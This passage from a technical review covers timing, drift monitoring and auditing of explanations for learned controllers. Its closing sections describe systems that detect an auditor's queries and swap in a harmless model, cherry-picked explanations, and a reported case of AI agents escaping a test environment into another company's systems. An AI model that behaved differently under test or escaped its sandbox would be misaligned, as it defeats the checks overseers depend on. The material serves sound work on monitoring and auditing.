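or 86.0% local agreement. Covering a whole day lowers this only to 83.3%, because the number of explanations enters through its logarithm. Keeping the bound at 97.0% for the whole hour would take 504 evaluations per period, five times the budget.

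The guarantee is weaker for importance scores. With 100 evaluations, the explainer can estimate one feature's Shapley value from 50 random feature orders, which puts the estimate within 0.38 of the true value with 95% confidence. The probability of a push to the right can change by at most 1 in total, so an error of 0.38 could easily change which feature seems most important.

### Four ways to meet the deadline

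Engineers can divide the work between the control period and the time outside it in four ways:

| Arrangement | Outside the period | Within the period | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample until the deadline | Little or nothing | Up to 100 evaluations | The region around the current state, loosely |
| Train an explainer | Training and testing, beforehand | One pass of the explainer | A large share of states, perhaps not the current one |
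| Look up a surrogate | Extraction and testing, beforehand | One path through a tree | A large share of states or of whole runs |
| Explain after the action | The whole explanation, afterwards | Storing the state and action | The stored state, as tightly as time allows |

Sampling within the period uses the current policy and state, so it still works if the policy changed a minute ago. The explainer has to be ready to stop at any moment, for example because reading the sensors took longer than usual. The bound for tests without disagreement allows this. It is 86.1% after 20 evaluations, 94.2% after 50 and 97.0% after 100, and the explainer can report the current figure whenever it stops. The bound can be false only if the rule agrees with the policy in every test until the bound exceeds the rule's true agreement rate, and the chance of that is below 5% no matter when the explainer stops.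 Hoeffding's margin needs a correction for early stopping. If the explainer may stop at any of ten checkpoints because the estimate looks good, it has to divide the failure probability by ten, which increases the margin after 100 evaluations from 13.6 to 17.3 points.

Training an explainer in advance moves almost all the computation out of the period. FastSVERL does this for Shapley values. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, do it for a different kind of explanation, which describes what the controller can expect from an action. Their video-streaming controller chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of video, and its reward combines quality, changes in quality and stalling. CrystalBox splits the Q-function into one part for each:

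$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a).$$

A network trained on simulated runs predicts the quantities used in each explanation. For example, the explanation for choosing medium video quality might be that high quality would probably make the video stall. One prediction took less than 10 ms, whereas estimating the same quantities with simulations run on demand took 50 to 250 ms.

Patel and colleagues argue that the predictions converge to the true values, but convergence does not bound the error after a finite amount of training. They measured a lower error on held-out recordings of network conditions than on the simulations. Their reference values came from sampled runs, so even a perfect predictor would have shown some error. An engineer could get an explicit guarantee from the kind of test used for Shapley explainers, but each reference value would have to be an average over many runs from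 the same state.

An explainer that keeps training after deployment can also disturb the controller's timing. *From Simulation to Reality* (2026) describes a learned controller for mobile radio links that keeps training separate from inference. A round of training takes about 6 ms on average, and waiting for it would delay inference unpredictably. The radio also keeps operating if inference times out. An explainer needs at least the same separation, since a controller can act without an explanation.

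A surrogate tree takes even less time to evaluate. The policy has already computed its action, so the monitor can compare it with the tree's action without running the policy again, and withhold the tree's explanation if they differ. Even when the actions match, the tree may give the wrong reason for the policy's choice.

The tree also makes much of the sampling within the period unnecessary, because engineers can test all its leaves before deployment. Each leaf is a local explanation that assigns one action to a region of states. For a tree with 16 leaves, testing 735 states per leaf and finding no disagreements guarantees at least 99% agreement in every leaf at once, with 99% confidence. This takes 11,760 evaluations, or 1.2 seconds. Within one period, the explainer can guarantee 97.0% agreement for one region, with 95% confidence. Leaves that fail can carry a warning or a lower bound.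 Finding 735 independent states is difficult for a leaf that the system rarely visits, and may require a simulator.

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) explains mobile-network controllers that use forecasts, for instance of bandwidth, by looking up stored statistics instead of a tree. For each input, it keeps a graph of up to 45 coarse situations, such as "throughput has risen, is high, and will probably drop", and records how often the controller took each action in each situation. An explanation takes about 0.65 ms because it needs no new evaluations of the policy. Using a separate graph for each input keeps the method small, but it can miss effects that depend on combinations of inputs. In the earlier example of a policy that pushes right exactly when the pole leans and swings in the same direction, neither input would seem to matter.

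Explaining an action after it is taken removes the deadline, but computing power is still limited. An explainer that uses 459 evaluations per state needs the spare time of five periods for each explanation, so it can explain only one action in five as the controller runs. It could instead work through the log at night. An hour of control produces 180,000 actions. To guarantee at least 99% local agreement for each, with 95% confidence that the guarantee holds for all of them at once, the explainer needs 1,503 evaluations per action without a disagreement. Running these evaluations for the whole hour of actions takes 7.5 hours.

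Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, combine several of these arrangements for a bank's fraud detector, which is a classifier, not a control policy. The detector has 200 ms for each card payment. They recommend computing SHAP scores for every payment, which typically takes less than 50 ms, and generating counterfactual explanations, which take about 100 ms, only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. They also recommend extracting a surrogate tree for auditors once a week. The times are typical figures for such tools, not measurements from the bank's system. A controller could divide the work in the same way, using a tree lookup for every action and a slow explanation for the few that trigger an alarm.

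### Making the surrogate the controller

An engineer can also discard the network and let the surrogate tree control the machine, which makes the explanation exact without any $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. But the tree may achieve a lower return than the network, and a tree large enough to avoid that loss may be too large to read.

Vos and Verwer measured how much performance is lost when a policy must be a decision tree with at most seven questions. They used 13 small tasks with between 16 and 2,424 states. A score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 1 matches the best policy of any size. In seven of the tasks, their solver proved within two hours that it had found the best such tree. These trees scored between 0.95 and 1, so keeping the policy readable lowered the score by at most 0.05 in those tasks.

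In the other six tasks, the solver ran out of time, and its trees scored between 0.43 and 0.92. Some of that shortfall comes from the search rather than the size limit, because on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the solver's tree scored 0.43, while VIPER found one within the same size limit that scored 0.80. VIPER did worse than the solver on a 12-by-12 grid with holes to avoid, where its tree scored 0.19 and the solver's scored 0.68. An engineer who wants a tree as the controller should probably try both methods and keep the better tree.

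Copying an existing policy exactly takes a larger tree than matching its return. For a robot moving through a 5-by-5-by-5 grid, one tool produced a tree with 68 questions to reproduce the optimal policy in every state. A seven-question tree whose actions could differ from that policy's earned the same return.

These results may not carry over to larger controllers, because the solver needs a complete model and a finite list of states, and engineers rarely have both for a machine with continuous sensor readings. Bastani and colleagues' 9,757-node half-cheetah tree would be a perfectly faithful explanation if it were the controller, but it is too large for anyone to read.

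A tree does have a clear advantage in timing, because it follows a single path and does one comparison per question. Hölscher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WCDT*, used static analysis to bound the running time of trees written as nested if-else statements. For trees of depth 10, the bound for a path with $q$ questions is close to

$$235.5 + 27.4\,q + 8.8\,j,$$

where $j$ is the number of times the processor has to jump to another part of the program instead of continuing with the next instruction. The unit is presumably processor cycles. Ten questions with ten jumps then take about 597 cycles, or 6 microseconds at 100 MHz, which would meet even the 45-microsecond limit for computations tied to a car's crankshaft. Swapping the if and else branches so that the slowest paths contain fewer jumps lowered the bound by up to 17% without changing any decision.

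The formula is an approximation fitted to the analysed bounds, so an engineer whose controller has a hard deadline still has to run the analysis on the finished tree. The bounds also assume a simple single-core processor that executes instructions in order, which is realistic for some embedded controllers but not for a desktop computer.

Neural networks can also have guaranteed running times. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports a network for a model racing car that is guaranteed to finish within 82.83 ms, inside its 100 ms control period. The guarantee depends on fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the timing analysis was too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline.

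This car would have only 17 ms left in each period, too little to guarantee even one more evaluation of the network. The running example allows 100 evaluations only because each one takes a small fraction of its control period. On the car, the explainer would have to use a tree or another fast model prepared in advance, or wait until after the action.

### When the explanation arrives late

An explanation of the state at time $t$ that arrives $d$ steps later describes a state the system may have left. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, give a formula for the delay of slow robot policies, and the same arithmetic works for explanations. If the computation takes $\tau$ seconds and the controller acts $f$ times a second, the delay is

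$$d = \lfloor \tau f \rfloor + 1$$

steps. The brackets mean rounding down, and the extra step is there because the result has to wait for the next action. At 50 Hz, 459 evaluations on a second processor take 45.9 ms and arrive three steps late. A formal explanation that takes one second arrives 51 steps late.

The delay matters less if the state changes slowly. Let $v$ be the most that the state can change in one step, and let $r$ be the distance from the explained state to the edge of the region in which the explanation holds. After $d$ steps the system is still in the region as long as

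$$d\,v \le r.$$

For example, a pole at 4° is in the region "pole between 3° and 5° to the right". If the pole can't move faster than 20° a second, it moves at most 0.4° per step, so it stays in the region for at least two steps. An explanation that takes three steps may arrive after the pole has left. Regions usually limit several variables, and the condition has to hold for each.

If someone has proved the rule for the whole region, an explanation that meets this condition is still correct when it arrives. If the rule has only passed a sampling test, the current state may be one of the exceptions. The rule's average accuracy over the region may also overstate its accuracy for a falling pole, because the pole moves towards the region's edge, where exceptions are probably more common.

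A similar bound exists for explanations of a stochastic policy. Suppose that the probability of pushing right, $f_R(s)$, changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states. Then

$$|f_R(s_{t+d}) - f_R(s_t)| \le K\,d\,v.$$

With $K = 0.05$ per degree, $v = 0.4°$ and $d = 3$, the probability can change by at most 0.06, so an explanation of the old probability is still roughly right.

No such $K$ exists for a deterministic policy with discrete actions. At an action boundary, where the policy switches from one action to another, the probability of pushing right jumps from 0 to 1 however small the change in state. The bound on the state's speed therefore helps only when the state is more than $d\,v$ from the nearest boundary.

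A pole-balancing controller crosses such boundaries all the time. Suppose the pole leans 4° to the right and swings right at 20° a second, and the policy always pushes in the direction of the swing. In the standard cart-pole simulation, one push to the right slows the swing to about 5° a second, and another makes the pole swing left, so the third push goes left. If the explanation of the first push arrives two steps late, the operator will read that the controller is pushing right because the pole is swinging right, while the controller is pushing left. A bound on the pole's angle wouldn't reveal that the explanation is out of date, because the angle has hardly changed.

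Patel and colleagues show two states of their video controller with similar chunk sizes, transmission times and buffer levels. The controller picks medium quality in one and high quality in the other, but LIME ranks the same inputs as most important in both. An operator who saw the explanation for one state while the controller was in the other could not tell.

Dong and colleagues' method for handling late actions suggests a way to handle late explanations. In their robots, a large network plans a sequence of movements from camera images. While the robot carries out one sequence, the network plans the next from an image that will soon be out of date. A small, fast network then adjusts that plan using the latest image. Similarly, a slow explainer could supply a rule and the region of states it covers, and a fast check could confirm that the current state is still in that region and that the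 policy's current action still fits the rule. If either condition fails, the monitor can label the explanation as being about the past.

On four tasks with real robots, including balancing a ball, Dong and colleagues raised the average success rate from 42% to 97%. The robots also received further training between the two measurements, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the delay had done. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that train policies with artificial delays, because they reduce the harm from slow computation without estimating how much of the loss it caused.

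Computation is only one source of delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that papers on network control report the decision period, the measurement delay, the delay before an action takes effect, and the inference time. It warns that a policy that is optimal in a simulated one-second loop can fail in a loop with a five-second delay. For explanations, the most useful figure would be how old the explained state is when the explanation arrives, since this includes both the measurement delay and the computing time.

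### Measured times

Most published timings of explanations are averages or typical values, not the upper bounds that a hard deadline requires.

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, timed explanations on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, as part of a 5G radio network. They explained a network that predicts data rates, not a control policy, but the computations would be similar. One prediction took about 5 ms. They compared three methods:

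- Attention weights, which the network computes anyway to decide how much each past time step counts, added 0.6 ms.
- Integrated gradients, which add up the output's gradients between a baseline input and the actual one, added 2.8 ms with five steps. This version also used attention weights.
- SHAP with 16 samples added about 15 ms. They timed it offline on similar inputs and didn't run it in the live system.

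Running the 16 predictions in parallel on the GPU helped, since they would have taken about 80 ms one after another. The SHAP scores still varied noticeably from run to run, and using enough samples to stabilise them was too slow.

Integrated gradients look like the best compromise in these results, but the evidence on fidelity is inconsistent. The text describes attention as the least faithful method, but in the paired comparison, integrated gradients scored 0.41 higher than SHAP on local fidelity and only 0.17 higher than attention, which suggests that SHAP was the least faithful. Local fidelity here is the share of local variation in the prediction that a linear explanation reproduces, and it comes with no stated failure probability.

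Control engineers have faced a similar problem with model predictive control, in which the controller runs an optimisation before every action. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to speed this up. Engineers can compute the answers in advance and store them in a table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of future steps the controller considers. A neural network trained to imitate the solver needs little memory and can be several orders of magnitude faster, but it loses the solver's guarantees of stability and of staying within limits unless the method specifically preserves them.

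*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) shows how much easier it is to speed up a controller than to keep its guarantee. A network replaced the solver on a robot arm and computed an action in 1 ms, 200 times faster than the solver. The arm then responded to a new target within 1 to 40 ms, instead of 400 to 800 ms. To make training easier, the researchers left out the obstacles around the arm and required only that it not hit itself.

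Nubert and colleagues planned to validate the network on whole trajectories, as Hertneck and colleagues had done for their reactor. But the network was accurate enough in only about 90% of the states they sampled. If those states are typical, a controller that acts 25 times a second exceeds the permitted error 2.5 times a second on average, so few trajectories would pass. They saw no failures in their experiments with the arm, but they acknowledge that the result falls short of a high-probability guarantee.

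Only the timings for the racing car's network and the if-else trees rest on worst-case analysis:

| What was timed | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, A100 GPU | 0.6 ms | Mean of 100 runs |
| Integrated gradients with attention, A100 GPU | 2.8 ms | Mean of 100 runs |
| SHAP with 16 samples, A100 GPU | About 15 ms | Offline estimate |
| SIA's explanation of a network controller | About 0.65 ms | Average |
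| CrystalBox's prediction of future rewards | Under 10 ms | Observed |
| Network controlling a robot arm | 1 ms | Observed |
| Network controlling a model racing car | 82.83 ms | Guaranteed worst case |
| If-else tree with ten questions | About 600 cycles | Fitted to worst-case bounds |

CrystalBox's time would just fit into the running example's 10 ms, but the conference paper doesn't name the hardware, so the time may not hold on another machine. Speed matters less for video streaming, where the controller decides once every few seconds and even a 250 ms simulation would finish in time.

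Reporting the longest of 100 runs would be more informative than reporting the mean, but the longest run still wouldn't be a worst-case time. If the runs are independent and typical of later use, the calculation used for 100 agreeing states gives 95% confidence that at least 97.0% of future runs will take no longer than the longest one observed. At 50 Hz, the other 3% could mean up to 1.5 longer runs per second on average.

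## Which assumptions fail in use, and can anyone check?

A running-time bound estimated from timed runs holds only if later runs resemble them. Guarantees about explanations depend on similar assumptions, any of which can fail once the controller is in use.

| Assumption | Guarantees that need it | How it fails in a control system |
|---|---|---|
| Test states occur as often as they will in use | Action agreement, tests of whole runs, conformal thresholds, probabilistic sufficient sets, Shapley values | A bearing wears, the load gets heavier, or operators start the machine from new positions |
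| The policy no longer changes | Everything prepared before deployment, including proofs | The controller keeps learning, or an update replaces the network |
| The controller observes the state accurately | Any claim about the machine and not just about its readings | A sensor sticks, drifts or reports late |
| The simulator is accurate | Tests on simulated states or runs, formal explanations of several steps | The simulator leaves out friction, delays or flexing parts |
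| The explainer is honest | Any guarantee that an outsider relies on | The supplier answers an auditor's queries with a different model |

Even a proof that covers every possible input, such as the one behind Chang and colleagues' exact trees, assumes that the running network has the same weights as the tested one. An engineer can easily check this by comparing checksums. Sensor faults are harder to notice. If the sensor for the pole's angle sticks at 4°, the network and its surrogate receive the same wrong reading and may still agree perfectly. The explanation "the policy pushes right because the pole leans right" then fits the reading, but the pole may not be leaning right.

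### When the states change

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the policy in 1% of states under the tested distribution $d$, and the machine now visits states with distribution $d'$. Let $B$ be the set of states in which the two disagree. The total variation distance between $d$ and $d'$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states. For the set $B$, this means

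$$d'(B) \le d(B) + \mathrm{TV}(d, d').$$

If the distance is 0.04, disagreement can rise from 1% to at most 5%, or from 1,800 to 9,000 wrong predictions an hour. It rises that far only if all the extra time goes to states where the surrogate is wrong.

Engineers rarely know this distance, because any one set of states gives only a lower limit. In Selfridge and colleagues' experiment, the share of time the pole spent within 1° of vertical fell from 22% to 8%, so the distance was at least 0.14. The bound therefore allows a surrogate that disagreed with the policy 1% of the time before the change to disagree 15% of the time or more afterwards. An upper limit has to hold for every set of states. Splitting each of the four cart-pole variables into ten ranges gives 10,000 cells to compare, and 40 variables would give $10^{40}$, nearly all of which would never appear in a log. Estimating the distance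 also requires states recorded under the new conditions, and an engineer who has those can instead run the surrogate on them and count the disagreements.

The same bound applies when the test states come from a simulator, with $d$ as the simulator's distribution and $d'$ as the real machine's. Guarantees for whole runs can weaken more, because small differences at each step add up. If the probabilities of the next state differ by 0.001 in total variation at each step, the distributions of 500-step runs can differ by up to 0.5. A surrogate that predicts 95% of simulated runs from start to finish might then predict only 45% of real ones.

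If an updated policy acts differently from the old one in a share $\eta$ of the tested states, the surrogate disagrees with the new policy in at most $\varepsilon + \eta$ of them. An engineer can measure $\eta$ by running the new policy on logged states. But the new policy also steers the machine into different states, so the bound must also include the distance between the old and new state distributions. Randomness in the machine is not a problem in itself, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a random task still counts as stable if the probabilities of its outcomes stay the same.

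### Checking the surrogate while the controller runs

A monitor can compare the policy's action with that of any surrogate, not only a tree, in every control period. This takes one extra evaluation per period, to compute the surrogate's action. A single disagreement doesn't show that the guarantee has failed, because even 99% agreement allows the two to differ in one period out of 100. The monitor therefore has to detect a rise in the rate of disagreement.

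Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step would cause too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound after each new observation, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly exceeded 10%.

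One monitoring method uses a lower bound on the current error rate that holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$. The method requires the correct answers, which may arrive late for a classifier. For a surrogate, the correct answer is the policy's action, which is available immediately.

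Monitoring errors also avoids alarms about harmless changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network that classifies handwritten digits on images that were blurred, had zigzag lines or had the digit moved. Only moving the digit consistently reduced accuracy by more than their tolerance, though this change would make little difference to a person.

This method averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a change in a long-running controller. If disagreement rises from 1% to 5% after 30 days, the overall average takes another ten days to reach 2%. Change detection solves this by preventing a good earlier record from offsetting recent disagreement. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give false-alarm guarantees for several such methods, including a version of CUSUM, a classical procedure that keeps a running score.

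To detect a rise from 1% to 5%, the monitor multiplies the score by $0.05/0.01 = 5$ after each disagreement and by $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$ after each agreement. If $L_n$ is the factor at step $n$, the score is

$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max\{M_{n-1},\, 1\}, \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $A$. Because the score restarts from 1 whenever it has fallen lower, a month of good agreement doesn't delay the alarm.

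The false-alarm guarantee follows from the average size of the factor. If the chance of a disagreement is at most 1% at every step, whatever happened before, the average factor is at most $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.9596 = 1$. Since $\max\{M, 1\}$ is at most $M + 1$, the expected score grows by at most 1 per step, so reaching $A$ takes at least $A$ steps on average. Setting $A$ to 129.6 million, the number of steps in 30 days at 50 Hz, gives an average of at least 30 days before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also states that the probability of a false alarm in the first $m$ steps is at most $m/A$, which is 1/30 for the first day.

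Once disagreement has risen to 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

$$0.05 \ln 5 + 0.95 \ln 0.9596 \approx 0.0413$$

per step. It has to reach $\ln A \approx 18.7$, which takes about 450 steps, or nine seconds. The surrogate makes about 23 wrong predictions in that time.

Shin and colleagues' method doesn't require independent observations, but the probability of a disagreement must stay within the 1% limit at every step, given everything that came before. Control data probably violate this condition, because disagreements tend to come in bursts even when the overall rate is 1%. Twelve disagreements in a row take a quarter of a second and raise the score from 1 to 244 million, which triggers the alarm. One remedy is to update the score only once a second, which works if states a second apart are nearly independent. Detection then takes about six minutes instead of nine seconds,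 with the same 30 days between false alarms.

Another remedy is to model the dependence. Saha and Ramdas construct a detector for a two-state process in which the chance of each next state depends on the present one. Here the states could be "agree" and "disagree". The detector doesn't need to know the old or the new probabilities, but it responds to any change in them, so it may also raise an alarm when the surrogate improves.

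Detection time also depends on how far the disagreement rate rises. With the factors above, the score tends to fall when the rate rises to only 2%, so the monitor may miss such a rise for a very long time. A score designed for a rise to 2% would detect it in about a minute and a half if disagreements were independent. Shin and colleagues average several scores, each designed for a different rise, and the average keeps the false-alarm guarantee.

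The controller doesn't always have to stop after an alarm, because the policy may be working well in states the surrogate wasn't built for. The monitor can stop showing the surrogate's explanations and use the spare time in each period to test simple rules around the current state. If a safety check depends on the surrogate, the system should switch to its backup controller. Engineers can also fit a new surrogate to the recent states and test it from scratch.

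This monitoring works for actions because the policy outputs the correct action at every step. It doesn't output Shapley values, so the monitor has to compute reference values from recent states. With four inputs and 1,000 evaluations per subset, one reference explanation takes 16,000 evaluations, which use up the spare time of 160 control periods. The monitor could check an amortised explainer only once every 3.2 seconds, and would take about 18 minutes to detect a rise in its failure rate from 1% to 5% at the same false-alarm rate. Comparing actions can't replace this check, because a surrogate that uses the wrong one of two redundant sensors predicts every action correctly until a sensor fails.

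### What an outside auditor can check

The developer of a controller can run the policy at any time, but a regulator or customer may have only a list of past actions and their explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how much such an outsider can establish. Their auditor receives $n$ independently drawn inputs, each with the model's output and a local explanation consisting of a region and a rule. The auditor can't choose the inputs or inspect the model.

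The auditor's task is to estimate $L_\gamma$, the share of explanations whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. The estimate may be off by $\varepsilon_2$, and the threshold $\gamma$ may be off by a relative error of $\varepsilon_1$. Let $\lambda$ be the locality, which is the probability of the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

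$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2)\;\lambda^{\,1 - c_1 \max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2)}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the required number of inputs is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. This is true even of very simple explanations, such as "the policy pushes right everywhere in this box".

Region size matters because the auditor can check a rule only on other inputs that fall in its region. If a region has a probability of one in a million, collecting 459 states from it requires observing about 459 million states, which takes 106 days of operation at 50 Hz. The proof shows that combining a few states from each of many regions is not enough. It constructs models in which about half of the explanations fail, and others in which slightly more fail, so that an auditor who sees only a handful of inputs per region learns nothing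 about which kind of model is being audited.

They also describe an audit that works if there is enough data. It splits the inputs into two groups, then uses the second group to check the explanations of the first. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

inputs. With $\gamma$ and both tolerances at 0.1, this comes to about a million inputs when the smallest region holds 1% of the states. The running example's controller visits that many in five and a half hours. For a smallest region of one in a million, the audit needs about 10 billion inputs, or more than six years of operation.

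Having many inputs makes this worse because accurate rules may hold only in tiny regions. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, all inputs lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. The model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. If an explainer may use only ball-shaped regions and linear rules, then for a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong in at least a sixth of its region or the region has a probability of at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With four inputs, the limit is 1 in 27. With 40 inputs, it is about 1 in $4 \times 10^{18}$, and a controller acting 50 times a second would enter the region at most about once in 2.6 billion years.

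The example is artificial, and a controller with 40 sensors may have regions that are much easier to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) refines this result for explanations that predict a single output throughout a region. It studies how to estimate the average output in the region around each input, which for such explanations is equivalent to estimating the local loss. Success is measured by the average squared error over all inputs, so a few tiny regions do little harm. The harm depends on the largest number of inputs one can choose so that none lies in another's region. If this number is at most 100, inputs whose regions have a probability of one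 in a million or less make up at most 0.02% of all inputs. But in high dimensions there can be very many small, separate regions, so Bressan and colleagues see their work as further support for the negative result.

They also show that the estimate can be impossible even for someone who knows the model's output for every input, because the average in a region depends on both the outputs and how often each input occurs there.

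### When the auditor can choose the states

A developer can check an explanation without waiting for the machine to enter the region it covers, because the policy can be evaluated at any state. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) checks Anchors explanations this way, by drawing inputs from inside the region and comparing the model's outputs with the explanation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of queries depends on the required precision but not on the probability of the region.

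This makes it feasible to audit an explainer in the running example. Suppose the auditor draws 463 independent states, gets an explanation for each, and tests each explanation's rule on 459 states from its region. If the rules never disagree with the policy, the auditor can be 99% confident that at least 99% of the explainer's explanations have a local loss below 1%. The auditor needs 463 explanations rather than 459 because a bad rule has a 1% chance of passing its own test. The 212,517 evaluations take 21 seconds, regardless of the size of the regions or the number of policy inputs.

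It is hard to draw states from a small region in the proportions in which they occur. A simulator that produces whole runs will rarely enter the region, just like the real machine. Drawing uniformly from a box is easy, but the result then applies to uniformly distributed states rather than to the states that occur in use. A tester who chooses the states therefore does not have to wait for the policy's outputs, but still needs to know the state distribution.

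An auditor who can query the policy may not need the explanation. To find out whether a model uses a particular input, the auditor can query pairs of states that differ only in that input and see whether the output changes. If the output never changes in 459 random pairs, the auditor can be 99% confident that it changes in less than 1% of pairs. This test takes fewer queries than verifying an explanation to the same precision with Hoeffding's inequality, so Yadav and colleagues recommend it when the explanations may be false.

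Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries such an audit needs. In one experiment on census data, the model was a decision tree with 1,158 nodes, and each answer came with the input's path through the tree. The auditor needed 10 queries on average to find that the tree used a person's gender, compared with 160 for random pairs.

Choosing the states doesn't help much if the policy behaves differently only in a rare situation that nobody knows about. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct a task with $M$ branches and $M$ policies. Each policy takes an unusual action in only one branch, and all earn the same return. The auditor knows the candidates and must identify which one is in use. Each query can rule out only one candidate, so the chance of success after $n$ queries is at most $(n+1)/M$. If the unusual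 action depends on one particular combination of 40 on/off inputs, $M$ is about 1.1 trillion, and identifying the policy with 99% probability takes almost three and a half years in the running example.

Shihab and colleagues stress that having many equally good policies makes an audit hard only if each query also reveals very little. Their example is consistent with the statistical guarantees. A branch that occurs once in a trillion runs hardly affects action agreement, so a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ still holds. But that guarantee doesn't protect against someone who knows the branch and can steer the machine into it.

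### Explainers that behave well only during tests

Queries at chosen states can also reveal that a test is under way. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack that Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. A program detects an auditor's queries because they look unlike the training data, and answers them with a harmless classifier instead of the biased one. A controller's supplier could do the same, since random states from a box often combine readings that never occur together on a real machine. The auditor can avoid detection by using only states from real logs, but few logged states fall in any one small region, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's limits apply again.

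Yadav and colleagues write that an auditor cannot tell if every answer and explanation comes from a model other than the one in use. They add that a supplier may have to give true outputs if the auditor already knows some of them. This is realistic for controllers because their actions leave traces. Suppose an auditor has recorded 459 independent states and the machine's action in each, without the supplier's help, and the supplied model reproduces every action. The auditor can then be 99% confident that the model matches the controller in at least 99% of normal states, though the two may still differ in unusual ones.

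Yadav and colleagues suggest that the supplier could hand the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries. A supplier that wants to keep the weights secret could use cryptography instead. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol in which the supplier proves, without revealing the model, that it used the same model throughout and computed the explanation correctly. This prevents the supplier from swapping in a harmless model for the audit, but not from training the model itself to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a further proof about how the model was trained.

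Cryptographers are also trying to reduce the work an auditor must do. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) presents protocols in which a model's owner carries out most of the evaluations behind a statistical claim and the auditor checks a much smaller number. The claim has to be about the average of a yes-or-no criterion over generated inputs. Whether the surrogate takes the same action as the policy is such a criterion, so the idea could be used for action agreement if both sides accept the simulator that generates the states.

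Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but newer evidence suggests that this depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access to the classifier's hidden layers when the task was to measure the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Access to the hidden layers was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had substituted the response to a different input. The classifiers were small and had only a few inputs, so the result may not carry over to large policies. It suggests that an auditor could measure action agreement from outputs alone but would need access to the network's hidden layers to catch a dishonest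 supplier.

Auditors often don't get that access. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

A supplier can also mislead an auditor without giving any false explanation, by choosing from many valid explanations the ones that make its model look best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that this can be hard to detect even for an auditor with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations. Sufficient feature sets have the same weakness. If two sensors are redundant, for example, the supplier can report a set that includes the healthy sensor and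 leaves out the faulty one that the network uses. The paper recommends standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect the selection afterwards. For the greedy deletion algorithm, this would mean fixing the order in which it tests the features, and the values that the other features may take, before anyone sees the results.
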